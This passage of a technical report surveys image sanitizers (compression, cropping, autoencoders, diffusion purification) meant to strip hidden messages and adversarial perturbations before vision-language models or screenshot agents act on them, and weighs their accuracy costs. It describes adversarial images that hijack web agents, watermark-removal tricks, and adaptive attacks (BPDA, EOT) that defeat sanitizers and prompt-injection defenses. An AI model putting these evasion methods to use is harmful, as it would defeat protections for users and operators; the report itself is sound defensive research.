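JPEG compression is less predictable in blocks that already contain detail. If the picture has a coefficient of 45 for the finest checks, the encoder rounds 45/99 to 0. Adding the 3-level signal raises the coefficient to 57, so the encoder rounds 57/99 to 1, which becomes 99 after decoding. The change of 3 levels has grown to about 25. JPEG compression therefore removes faint, fine signals well from smooth areas such as paper or sky, but in busy areas it acts more like added noise. It also hardly changes large shapes. This fits the finding in the previous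 section that median filtering and JPEG compression did almost nothing to stop words built into foliage and fabric.

### Random resizing and cropping

Random cropping and resizing cuts a few randomly chosen rows and columns from the edges of the picture, then resizes the remainder to the model's input size. The content barely changes, but every output pixel is a new mixture of old ones. A vision encoder that works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels also divides the picture differently. If the content moves seven pixels to the left, seven of the sixteen columns in each patch were previously in the neighboring patch.

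Signals that depend on exact positions are the most vulnerable. In the tests by Amritha and colleagues, rotating the picture by a few degrees or more left 47% to 49% of the message bits wrong, about as many as filtering did. The PSNR fell to 20–26 dB, but this overstates the visible damage, as it did for the shifted photograph in the capacity section.

Choosing the crop at random matters because an attacker who knows the exact crop can compute a signal for it. An attacker might still find a signal that works for most crops, and Hong found that training a hiding method on cropped and resized images made it much more robust. If an agent clicks on screenshots, the software must also record each crop and scale factor so it can convert the agent's coordinates back to the original screen.

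### Learned autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. The list is too short to describe everything, so the network learns to keep what pictures of that kind usually contain. The rebuilt picture tends to leave out a hidden signal that doesn't resemble ordinary content.

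In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained such a network on 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, none of which contained a hidden message. The network reduced each digit's 784 pixels to 128 numbers. The researchers then hid one digit inside another by three methods. The first and simplest stores the secret picture in the low-order bits of the cover image. The second uses a neural network to adapt the secret to the cover, and the third uses one to produce a pattern that fits any cover. SUDS made all three kinds of secret unrecognizable, but mild Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 5 levels, stopped only the third.

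They also tested SUDS against a danger raised in the capacity section, that an attacker has trained the model to respond to hidden patterns. They hid a second digit in 40% of a digit classifier's training images and labeled those images with the hidden digit. The trained classifier named the hidden digit in 93% of 5,000 test images. When SUDS sanitized the images first, that fell to 0.56%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point. The result is encouraging, but the network had only ten simple shapes to learn. On small color photographs, SUDS still removed the secrets but visibly blurred the pictures.

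Corley, Lwowski and Hoffman, in *Destruction of Image Steganography using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a purifier on images produced by four known steganography algorithms. They added a second network, trained to tell purified images from originals, which pushed the purifier toward sharper images. They report that the purifier changed 82% of the image's bits at a PSNR of 41 dB, compared with 52% at 10 dB for a wavelet filter.

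Those figures can't settle how well it works, because they count changed bits in the image rather than errors in the hidden message. A few changed bits in the right places would disrupt the message more than many elsewhere. A PSNR of 41 dB corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 levels, which would rarely flip so many bits of an eight-bit value, so the 82% may count something else, such as changed pixels. The comparison also looks wrong. At 10 dB the filtered pictures would be worse than a gray rectangle, yet the paper describes their visual quality as adequate.

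### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. Purification uses the same ability to rebuild a picture that somebody supplies. The software first mixes the picture with random noise up to a chosen step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the incoming picture with its pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, ε is random Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step toward 0 at the last. If ᾱₜ is 0.96, for example, the picture keeps 98% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels. The model then estimates the noise and removes it, in one step or many small ones. It replaces whatever the noise destroyed with details that are likely in pictures of this kind.

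A small t preserves detail but may leave the hidden signal readable. A large t obscures the signal along with small features of the picture, which the model then fills in, so a smudged 3 on a receipt could come back as a clean 8. The next section covers how to measure such losses.

In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) replaced the autoencoder in SUDS with a publicly available diffusion model and called the result DM-SUDS. They hid 1,000 small color photographs inside others by the same three methods. A sanitizer passed if the sanitized picture's correlation with the original cover was at least 0.95 and the extracted secret's correlation with the true secret was at most 0.30. Each table cell lists three values, for secrets in low-order bits, secrets adapted to the cover and secrets that fit any cover.

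| Sanitizer | PSNR of the picture (dB) | Correlation of the extracted secret | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.8 / 21.1 / 22.0 | 0.02 / 0.50 / 0.39 | none |
| Noise added to frequency coefficients | 24.2 / 23.1 / 24.4 | 0.02 / 0.83 / 0.82 | low-order bits only |
| SUDS | 23.0 / 22.7 / 23.3 | 0.00 / 0.24 / 0.04 | none |
| DM-SUDS | 26.2 / 24.9 / 26.7 | 0.01 / 0.25 / 0.04 | all three |

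SUDS removed every secret and failed only because it damaged the pictures too much. Noise strong enough to spoil the photographs still left recognizable traces of the secrets that neural networks had hidden. DM-SUDS passed all three tests but took about 100 milliseconds per 32-by-32-pixel image, while SUDS took less than one. Images of 128 by 128 pixels took about two seconds each. At that rate, a picture of 768 by 512 pixels would take most of a minute, although diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the picture are much faster.

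One harder case among the larger images used a hiding method designed to survive JPEG compression. The extracted secret had a correlation of 0.30, exactly at the limit. If the sender had allowed more margin, or the transformation had been slightly weaker, the correlation would probably have stayed above the limit.

In another experiment, Robinette and colleagues ran the denoiser on the picture without adding noise first. The secrets disappeared at some settings but could still be made out at the highest step. The denoiser alone is therefore unreliable, and most of the protection comes from the noise. Robinette and colleagues describe step 500 as halfway through a 1,000-step schedule, but their output at step 1,000 is a blurred picture, and a true final step would have left no trace of the original. Their noise was probably weaker than the step numbers suggest, so a builder should set the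 noise by its measured strength rather than copy a step number.

### What the noise guarantees

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on what any detector can find after the noise. Let Δ be the total size of the hidden change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole picture, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. A detector that wrongly flags a share ε₁ of unmarked pictures must then miss at least this share of the marked ones:

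Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − L · Δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. L describes how much the change grows or shrinks in the representation where the software adds noise, and is 1 if the software adds it directly to the pixels. If L is 1 and σ is 1.16 times Δ, as in one of their tests, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures misses at least 93% of marked ones. The denoiser can't weaken this guarantee, because no later processing can restore information that the noise has destroyed.

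The condition is hard to meet in practice because Δ adds up over every pixel. The one-bit pattern in the capacity section changed each of about a million pixels by 2.55 levels, which makes Δ about 2,600. With noise of 25 levels, Δ/σ is about 100, and the formula gives no guarantee. Purification still removes many signals at similar noise levels because real receivers are imperfect and the denoiser tends to discard unnatural patterns. Only experiments can show how well it works against a particular receiver.

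Many diffusion models add noise to a compressed version of the picture, which can make a hidden signal easier or harder to remove. In a simplified calculation by Zhao and colleagues, reducing the picture to fewer numbers shrinks a random mark while leaving natural content intact. Going from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 would shrink such a mark about sevenfold. But an adversarial perturbation is not random, since the attacker computes it to have a large effect on a neural network. Zhao and colleagues warn that compression may make such a mark much larger instead, and that it would then be harder to remove in a neural representation than in the pixels. This is an argument for adding the noise to the pixels when the perturbation targets a vision encoder.

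### Which watermarks survived regeneration

The largest body of tests comes from watermark removal, where many research groups have tried to erase marks that others designed to last. Zhao and colleagues watermarked 500 photographs and 500 generated images using four methods, then regenerated the images with autoencoders or a diffusion model. They counted a mark as present if a detector correctly read at least about 70% of a 32-bit message or about 60% of a 96-bit one. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks made by three of the methods.

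The diffusion model removed the fourth, StegaStamp, only when it added a lot of noise. StegaStamp also alters the picture much more than the others, lowering the PSNR to about 28 dB, compared with 38 to 42 dB. Its developers trained it to withstand noise, changes of perspective and cropping. Ding and colleagues' limit of 16 levels allows an attacker to lower the PSNR to 24 dB, so a sanitizer builder should expect signals at least as hard to remove as StegaStamp.

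A fifth method, Tree-Ring, withstood every transformation in the same study. It places a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts, so the mark affects the composition of the whole picture as well as its fine detail. The detector runs the generation process backward to recover that noise. It still found at least 99.4% of the marks after blurring, JPEG compression, added noise or regeneration. The mark survives regeneration because it lies in what the picture shows and how its parts are arranged, which regeneration preserves.

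Yet a simple shift could remove it without a generative model. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, moved pictures carrying a variant of the Tree-Ring mark seven pixels sideways, then restored the seven leftmost columns from the original to hide the seam. This disrupted the mark because the detector checks the phases of waves in the picture, which depend on position. A sanitizer that combines purification with a random shift addresses both weaknesses with little extra computation.

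Their competition, "Erasing the Invisible", had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Teams knew the watermarking methods in only one of the tracks. According to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025), the five best teams in each track removed the marks from at least 89% of the images on average while preserving high quality. Shamshad and colleagues won both tracks, removing the marks from 96.3% of the images when they knew the methods and 95.7% when they didn't.

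Knowing the watermarking method helped a great deal. For StegaStamp, the winners produced 1,000 pairs of pictures carrying opposite messages and trained an autoencoder to turn one into the other. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes how the team that came fifth overall cleaned all 150 StegaStamp images with a technique aimed at that one scheme. A sanitizer can't prepare this way for unknown senders.

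Even in the track without prior knowledge, the winners had advantages over an automatic sanitizer. They inspected the images by hand, sorted them into four groups by the traces they found, and could check their results against the organizers' detector up to five times a day. Images with a square pattern in their frequencies needed only very light diffusion followed by the seven-pixel shift. Images with no visible traces needed four times the diffusion strength and lost some fine detail. In separate tests, PSNR dropped sharply, from 26 to 22 dB, at a strength between those two settings.

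Shamshad and colleagues' failed attempts are as useful to someone building a sanitizer as their successful ones. Repeating the diffusion process four times removed most watermarks but washed out the textures. Redrawing each picture from a caption and an outline of its edges produced convincing images, but most of the watermarks remained. They explain that guidance can carry the watermark over when it ties the new picture closely to the old one, pixel by pixel.

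The same risk applies to any method that redraws the picture from scratch. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a removal method called CtrlRegen, which starts from noise that contains no trace of the watermark. But the generator still needs guidance on what to draw, and that guidance can carry a hidden signal.

### Purification for vision-language models

Most of these experiments measured whether a decoder could still extract a message. For a vision-language model, the test is whether its answer changes, and far fewer such results exist. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents DiffCAP, a defense that adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model before the image reaches a vision-language model. The evaluation covers captioning, question answering, and image classification,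 with both ordinary and adversarially altered images.

The study compares DiffCAP with three other purification methods: JPEG compression with trainable settings; DiffPure, an earlier diffusion method that works on the pixels; and CLIPure, which cleans the vector that the vision encoder CLIP produces from the image. Two other methods leave the image unchanged and retrain the encoder to resist perturbations. Retraining avoids any loss of image detail, but it requires the ability to replace the encoder, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

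These tests are better evidence about wrong captions and labels than about obedience to a hidden command. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can succeed in many ways, but one who wants a particular sentence needs a much more specific effect, which purification might disrupt more easily. DiffCAP's evaluation predates the attack by Ding and colleagues, who don't mention purification, so neither study shows whether DiffCAP would have stopped that attack.

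Sample size also limits what such a study can support. DiffCAP's evaluation used 500 images for captioning, 500 for question answering, and 1,000 for labeling. Even a perfect result on that many images would be enough evidence only for the limit set for the example photo classifier, not for the stricter limits set for the receipt reader and the screenshot agent.

The three tasks also tolerate different amounts of purification. A photo classifier can use strong diffusion or a heavy blur. For the receipt reader, flattening everything near the paper's brightness removes faint text without relying on a generative model to reconstruct digits, and a random crop with mild noise can then disturb finer perturbations. The screenshot agent can tolerate little of this processing. If the agent's own software takes the screenshots, it can apply stronger treatment to the individual pictures on a web page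 before the browser displays them, keeping the browser's own labels and buttons sharp.

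## Measuring the damage to ordinary images

The operator has to find out whether the model needs any of the detail that a sanitizer removes from harmless images.

### How a good picture can lose a decimal point

PSNR gives too little weight to small marks, as the capacity section showed. A common alternative, structural similarity (SSIM), has the same weakness. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, typically 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results over the whole picture. Identical pictures score 1.

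Suppose the print in a grayscale photo of a receipt is 60 brightness levels darker than the paper, with strokes two pixels wide and a decimal point two pixels square. A sanitizer blurs the photo by averaging over 5-by-5-pixel windows, then sets every pixel within 10 levels of the paper's brightness to that brightness. After the blur, a long stroke is 60 × 2/5 = 24 levels darker than the paper, but the decimal point is only 60 × 4/25 = 9.6 levels darker. The second step therefore deletes the decimal point and keeps the digits, so 12.50 becomes 1250.

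The missing decimal point took up four of the image's 600,000 pixels. If nothing else changed, the PSNR would be 64 dB, and SSIM would stay above 0.999 even if every window touching the point scored zero. Brightening the whole receipt by 10 levels leaves it just as readable but gives a PSNR of only 28 dB.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *MedFM-Robust* that SSIM is a poor guide to a model's performance. They damaged medical images in 40 ways and adjusted the strength until SSIM fell into one of five bands between 0.98 and 0.50. MedGemma, a medical model, lost an average of 3.1 percentage points when answering questions about the damaged images. A version fine-tuned to mark the location of structures fell from 65.4% to 22.3% across the same SSIM bands.

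*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared quality measures with models' test scores for images compressed by 11 methods. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, PSNR tracked the scores better than other measures. On most general tests, measures that compare features computed by a neural network did better. PSNR can therefore help rule out bad settings for a document reader, but it can't show that a setting is safe.

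### Comparing answers with the sanitizer on and off

The accuracy test in the requirement, run with the sanitizer on and off, is a better guide. The tester should compare the answers image by image, because a net loss of one percentage point could mean that the sanitizer spoiled 1% of the answers and corrected none, or that it spoiled 6% and corrected 5%.

The tester should also run the model twice without the sanitizer to see how much its answers vary. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the font, size, style and color of printed text. Mild JPEG compression appeared to raise GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53.5% to 61.8%, but the model had scored 59.9% on unaltered images in the study's main test. The researchers attribute such differences to variation in commercial services' responses, so most of the apparent gain may be chance.

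The choice of test matters as much. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced, gave unchanged answers on the general test MME when JPEG compression stayed below a threshold measured for each model. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) similarly found that only one pair among nine models swapped places in the MME ranking across four JPEG settings. The same settings changed the ranking much more on a test of judging the relative depth of marked points, even though people can hardly tell the resulting images apart. An operator whose agent has to locate small marks would learn little from MME.

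### Losses on different kinds of images

Purification harms text reading far more than object recognition. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* includes results on harmless images for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. The first two columns of scores are percentages of correct answers, and the caption score measures agreement with human-written captions.

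| Treatment | Questions about photographs | Questions about text in photographs | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 37.1 | 115.5 |
| Trainable JPEG | 68.8 | 34.6 | 113.3 |
| DiffPure | 67.3 | 20.9 | 106.5 |
| DiffCAP | 70.3 | 28.3 | 120.4 |

With DiffPure, the model lost about a tenth of its correct answers about photographs and 44% of those about text. DiffCAP, which stops adding noise once the encoder's output settles, still reduced correct answers about text by 24%. The DiffCAP paper says that the method "introduces no noticeable degradation in fidelity". That is a fair description of the captions, which improved, but not of the answers about text.

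Extreme compression also does more damage to images of text than to general images. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality settings from 1 to 6 lowered the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by an average of 18 points out of 100 on SEEDBench, a general test, and 335 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, which tests text reading. No sensible sanitizer would compress images that heavily. Larger models did not consistently lose less, so an operator can't count on one to make up for the damage.

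Zhou and colleagues tested more recent models on images of printed text with milder damage. On clean images, Gemini 3 Flash identified 66.7% of the text's visual properties correctly, the best result of 15 models. Blur lowered its score by 17.3 points and JPEG compression by 10.2. Shrinking the images to a quarter of their width and height lowered the scores of both Gemini and GPT-5.2 by more than 12 points. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under all types of damage, so blur erased most of Gemini's lead over it. These scores measure how well the models recognize what print looks like, and the models may still have read the words correctly. The losses matter to an operator whose documents use bold type or font size to convey meaning.

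This evidence doesn't show how sanitizers affect charts specifically. OCRBench includes some charts in its questions about documents, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those results separately. A system that reads charts needs its own test, with questions about thin lines, axis labels and similar colors in a legend.

Even mild compression can make web agents less accurate. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested agents that shop and book from screenshots. They sanitized only the product images, the approach suggested in the previous section. JPEG compression at quality 75 still reduced the agents' accuracy from 100% to 89.3%. The researchers used open models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, so a current commercial agent might lose less accuracy.

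Medical images produced the largest loss for a commercial model. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on questions about scans and other medical images fell 36.1 points from 67.0%, while GPT-4o mini's fell about 6 points from 50.0%. The exact figure for Gemini is uncertain because the study also reports that the most harmful kinds of damage, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lowered scores by about 8 points each. If that is an average over all five models, it is too low to be consistent with Gemini's loss.

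The study's BLEU scores for captions of medical images barely changed. BLEU counts the word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption. A caption that places a tumor in the left lung instead of the right has almost all the same words as the correct one, so a stable score is weak evidence that the captions are still accurate enough for a clinic to use.

### Letters that purification invents

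Blur and JPEG compression leave visible damage to letters, but a generative model may turn a damaged letter into a clean, incorrect one. This fault is best described in research on super-resolution, which uses generative models to add detail to low-resolution pictures. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) explains that common training methods reward a realistic appearance and treat characters as fine texture rather than as symbols with one correct reading, which can produce sharp but incorrect characters. *TGSR* (2026) reports that diffusion models often generate text that is not in the true image, and that existing models often distort text where the input is heavily degraded. A purifier degrades its own input by adding noise, so it is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes.

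Zhang and colleagues measured a related effect in generative compression, which stores very little of a picture and has a model fill in the rest. On SEEDBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.5 points with StableCodec, a generative method, and 4.0 with ELIC, a learned method without a generative model. But on OCRBench, which is scored out of 1,000, it lost 662 points with StableCodec and 87 with ELIC.

File size accounts for part of that gap, because the generative methods generally stored fewer bits. A fairer comparison uses an older model, Qwen-Chat-7B, and files of almost equal size, at 0.11 bits per pixel for the generative method RDEIC and 0.12 for ELIC. The total scores were nearly the same, at 327 for RDEIC and 336 for ELIC. But with RDEIC the model was better at recognizing text (151 points to 138) and much worse at extracting specific facts from documents (24 to 43). This may be because a generator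 can restore a common word from its general shape but can't do the same for a particular number.

Purifying faces and medical scans carries a similar risk. A purifier may turn a blurred face into a typical one that looks like somebody else. If its training images showed mostly healthy tissue, it may smooth away a small lesion. It may also turn noise into something that looks like a lesion. Cui and colleagues tested damaged scans rather than purified ones, so their figures don't include these errors.

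A tester can catch invented text by using images of random serial numbers and prices, which a model can't guess from context. The tester should score each answer as correct, unreadable or wrong. Suppose one sanitizer makes 1% of totals unreadable and another makes 0.3% wrong. The second is more accurate but may do more harm, because a wrong total may go straight into the accounts, while a user can type in a total that the model reports as unreadable.

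TGSR reduces the problem by detecting regions where diffusion is likely to invent text and steering them toward an ordinary enlargement made without it. A purifier could similarly spare text regions, but the attacker would then know where the treatment is weakest and could put the hidden signal in or around text.

### Processing time and cost

A blur or JPEG pass takes milliseconds, but purification takes much longer, mostly because of the denoising. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* reports about 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure and 1.1 for DiffCAP, which needs fewer denoising steps. The main experiments ran on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. If renting one costs $2 per hour, purifying a million images costs about $1,280 with DiffPure and $610 with DiffCAP. The delay may matter more than the price, since an agent that takes 30 screenshots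 per task would spend an extra 33 seconds waiting for DiffCAP.

Faster purification can also weaken the defense. *VideoPure* (2025) compared methods for purifying video on a consumer graphics card. A slow version of DiffPure took 37.8 seconds and averaged a defense score of 70.6%. A faster version took 3.0 seconds but averaged only 49.8%. VideoPure's own method took 8.5 seconds and averaged 82.3%, so a better design can improve on slow DiffPure in both speed and protection.

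### Choosing an operating point

A sanitizer's operating point is the strength at which it runs. To choose it, the operator measures accuracy and attack success at several strengths and looks for one that meets both limits in the requirement. For the example photo classifier, the limits are a loss of 2 percentage points of accuracy and 1 successful attack in 100. The following figures for a blur are invented.

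| Strength | Accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 points | 40% |
| Light | 0.4 points | 9% |
| Medium | 1.5 points | 0.6% |
| Strong | 6 points | 0.1% |

Only the medium blur meets both limits, but the operator must also check whether the test was large enough. If 18 of 3,000 attacks succeeded, the true rate is below 0.9% with 95% confidence, which is low enough. If 6 of 1,000 succeeded, the measured rate would be the same, but the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

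The accuracy loss needs the same check. Suppose that, out of 5,000 harmless images, the blur made 105 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct. The net loss is 75 answers, or 1.5 percentage points, and the true loss is below 1.9 points with 95% confidence. The operator should repeat both measurements on new images, because choosing the best of several settings tends to favor one that scored well partly by chance.

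The results can be plotted as a curve, with lost accuracy on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis. The limits on accuracy loss and attack success mark out a rectangle in the lower left corner, and any setting inside it is acceptable. A useful transformation produces a curve that drops steeply at first, because it destroys the attack before it harms the task. If the curve slopes down gradually, each gain in security comes with a similar loss of accuracy.

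*DRIFT* (2026) found that lowering JPEG quality steeply reduced the success rate of an attack on simulated robots, in which a small patch in the camera image made them fail their tasks. At quality 75 and above, the attack succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks. At quality 50 and below, it succeeded at most 12% of the time on three of the groups. On the fourth group, called Long, the success rate leveled off at 16% to 21% even at quality 10, so a single curve for all tasks would have hidden that compression worked less well on this group.

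DRIFT also avoids a common mistake in measuring attack success. A sanitizer that makes a robot useless would also stop it from doing what an attacker wants, so DRIFT compares attacked and unattacked runs at the same JPEG quality and counts only the additional failures. Without an attack, the robots completed between 71% and 100% of their tasks across all settings. That range is too wide to show which quality setting would satisfy a strict limit on lost accuracy.

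### When no setting is acceptable

Han and colleagues measured both quantities for web agents. Their attack changed pixels in one product image by up to 16 brightness levels to make the agent choose that product.

| Treatment of product images | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur with a radius of 1 | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
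| Noise of up to 8 levels | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise of up to 16 levels | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The example requirement for an agent reading screenshots allowed an accuracy loss of 0.5 points and one successful attack in 10,000. Only the blur meets the accuracy limit, and it lets through about 8,250 attacks in 10,000. Doubling the noise lowers attack success by 36 points and accuracy by 32, so stronger noise would probably make the agent too inaccurate to use before it stopped the attack. The researchers don't describe adapting the attack to these treatments, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often.

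Sometimes the curve is almost flat. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack on two robot models that still succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases at JPEG quality 10. With reduced bit depth or added noise, the rate was 98% to 100% at every strength tested. Without an attack, the rates were 23% and 14%. When the curve is this flat, the operator can only try a different kind of transformation or stop relying on transformations.

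If the curve slopes down but misses the rectangle, the operator may still be able to reach it by accepting fewer kinds of images, for example by refusing photos with print that is too small, and testing again. Retraining the model on sanitized images can also recover some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL and heavily compressed JPEGs. On a test of whether the model can tell if a certain object is in a photograph, compression had lowered the score from 86.2 to 49.9, and retraining raised it to 79.4. On the general test SEEDBench, retraining recovered only 3.8 of the 13.3 points lost.

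Most of the remaining loss is detail that is no longer in the picture. In a related experiment, text recovered least, and an adapted vision encoder regained about 53 of 1,000 points on OCRBench. Retraining also changes the model under attack, so the operator would have to measure attack success again. If no setting meets the limits even then, the operator should not loosen them to fit the best one available, because they describe how much harm the application can tolerate. The operator then has to give the model less power to act on what it reads or stop accepting images from strangers.

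## Testing against attackers who know the sanitizer

Blocking old attack images is weak evidence that a sanitizer will block new ones. Attackers designed the old images to work on the model alone, so the images may depend on fine details that compression destroys. An attacker who knows about the compression can search for an image that still works afterward. An attack designed to get past a known defense is called an adaptive attack.

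In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers gain by knowing the defense. They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. One defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Ready-made attacks on this defense had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

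These defenses all handle text, so the study is mainly evidence about how to test image sanitizers. Images may be even easier to attack, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, and simple gradient methods have broken image defenses for years. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable for text, because words can't be adjusted that finely.

### Computing an attack through a sanitizer

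A gradient lists, for every pixel value, how much a small increase would raise the chance of the answer the attacker wants. The attacker moves each value slightly in the direction that raises this chance, computes the gradient again and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, while keeping every change below a chosen limit. If a sanitizer g processes the image x before the model f does, the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)).

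Some sanitizers leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Bit-depth reduction, for example, may turn every pixel value from 192 to 223 into the same number. Raising a value from 200 to 201 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack program makes no progress. The image can still be vulnerable, because raising the value to 224 would change the output by 32 levels. JPEG compression causes the same difficulty because it also rounds numbers.

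Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real sanitizer to find out what the model receives, but computes the gradient as if the sanitizer had changed nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = g(x)

This works because a useful sanitizer returns a picture much like the one it received. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. If a sanitizer changes the picture more, the attacker can compute the gradient from a smooth function that imitates it, while still running the picture through the real sanitizer. When Athalye and colleagues ran the imitation instead of the real defense, their attacks became far weaker or failed.

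Random sanitizers are also hard to attack, because a change to the image that helps the attack with one random crop may hurt it with the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws, for example, 20 random crops at each step, computes the gradient for each, and uses the mean to adjust the image. The resulting perturbation tends to work for most crops, including ones the attacker never drew. The attacker has to know what kinds of crops the sanitizer makes, but not which one it will make next. If a sanitizer both rounds and randomizes, the attacker can combine EOT with the method for rounding.

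An attacker needs neither method against a fixed crop or resize. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that these operations have ordinary gradients, so the attacker can treat the sanitizer and the model as a single network.

### How JPEG and random resizing fell

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on nine defenses newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers had argued that these defenses withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading, and the attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

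One of the papers whose defenses were broken had proposed five sanitizers: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild parts of the picture. The best had kept a photo classifier's accuracy above 60% under attack. Adaptive attacks lowered that accuracy to 0% and made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time.

Another defense resized each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels per side and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack on a larger set of combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by averaging over random samples of the combinations, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack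 as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten random draws.

PixelDefend, a forerunner of diffusion purification, rebuilt images with an earlier kind of generative model. Its accuracy under attack dropped from a reported 46% to 9%.

Later tests had similar results. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) tested six older defenses, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, against 50 rounds of BPDA. All but one ended with an accuracy below 5%. Defenses that added random operations did much better, but BPDA alone does not average over the randomness, so EOT is the more informative test for them.

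These were attacks on classifiers, which fail if they give any wrong label. An injected instruction has to make the model produce a particular action or sentence, which is harder than causing an error. The attacks that always produced the label the attacker chose are therefore more relevant than those that only caused mistakes, although a label contains much less information than a sentence.

### Diffusion purification under stronger tests

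Purification took longer to break, partly because an attacker has to compute the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Early tests therefore used approximations, which made the defense look stronger than it was.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They tested two purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. *ADBM* (2024) continued this work with exact gradients and more averaging. In *ADBM*'s comparison, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 51.1% with Lee and Kim's method and 45.8% with the newer one, down from the 71.3% originally reported.

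*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the software that earlier researchers had used to compute gradients. It also criticized most tests for purifying the finished attack image only once. Purification is random, so an image that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already made the same criticism.

The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that a classifier still labeled correctly. The researchers used different classifiers and attack programs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

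| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Older gradient methods | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| Lee and Kim's gradients | 46.8% | 24.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all of 10 purified copies must be right | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of 10 copies | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, broad patterns, majority vote of 128 copies | 3.1% | 0.4% |

In all rows except the last, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. With a majority vote, DiffPure still protected about two images in five, which is a real benefit because such attacks reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

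For the last row, Kassis and colleagues spread the changes smoothly over neighboring pixels, because the purifier's noise easily covers fine patterns but not broad ones. They also replaced the 8-level limit with a limit on how different the picture should look to a person. The new limit gave the attacker more freedom, but it is also closer to the one a real attacker faces. Blur and JPEG compression are also weak against broad patterns, so adding them to a purifier may not help much.

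A newer purifier, TARO, may do better. *TARO* (2026) reports that its method remained substantially more robust under the broad-pattern attack, while DiffPure and a simpler method had 0% accuracy. But DiffPure also looked strong in its first tests, so other groups need to test TARO before an operator relies on it.

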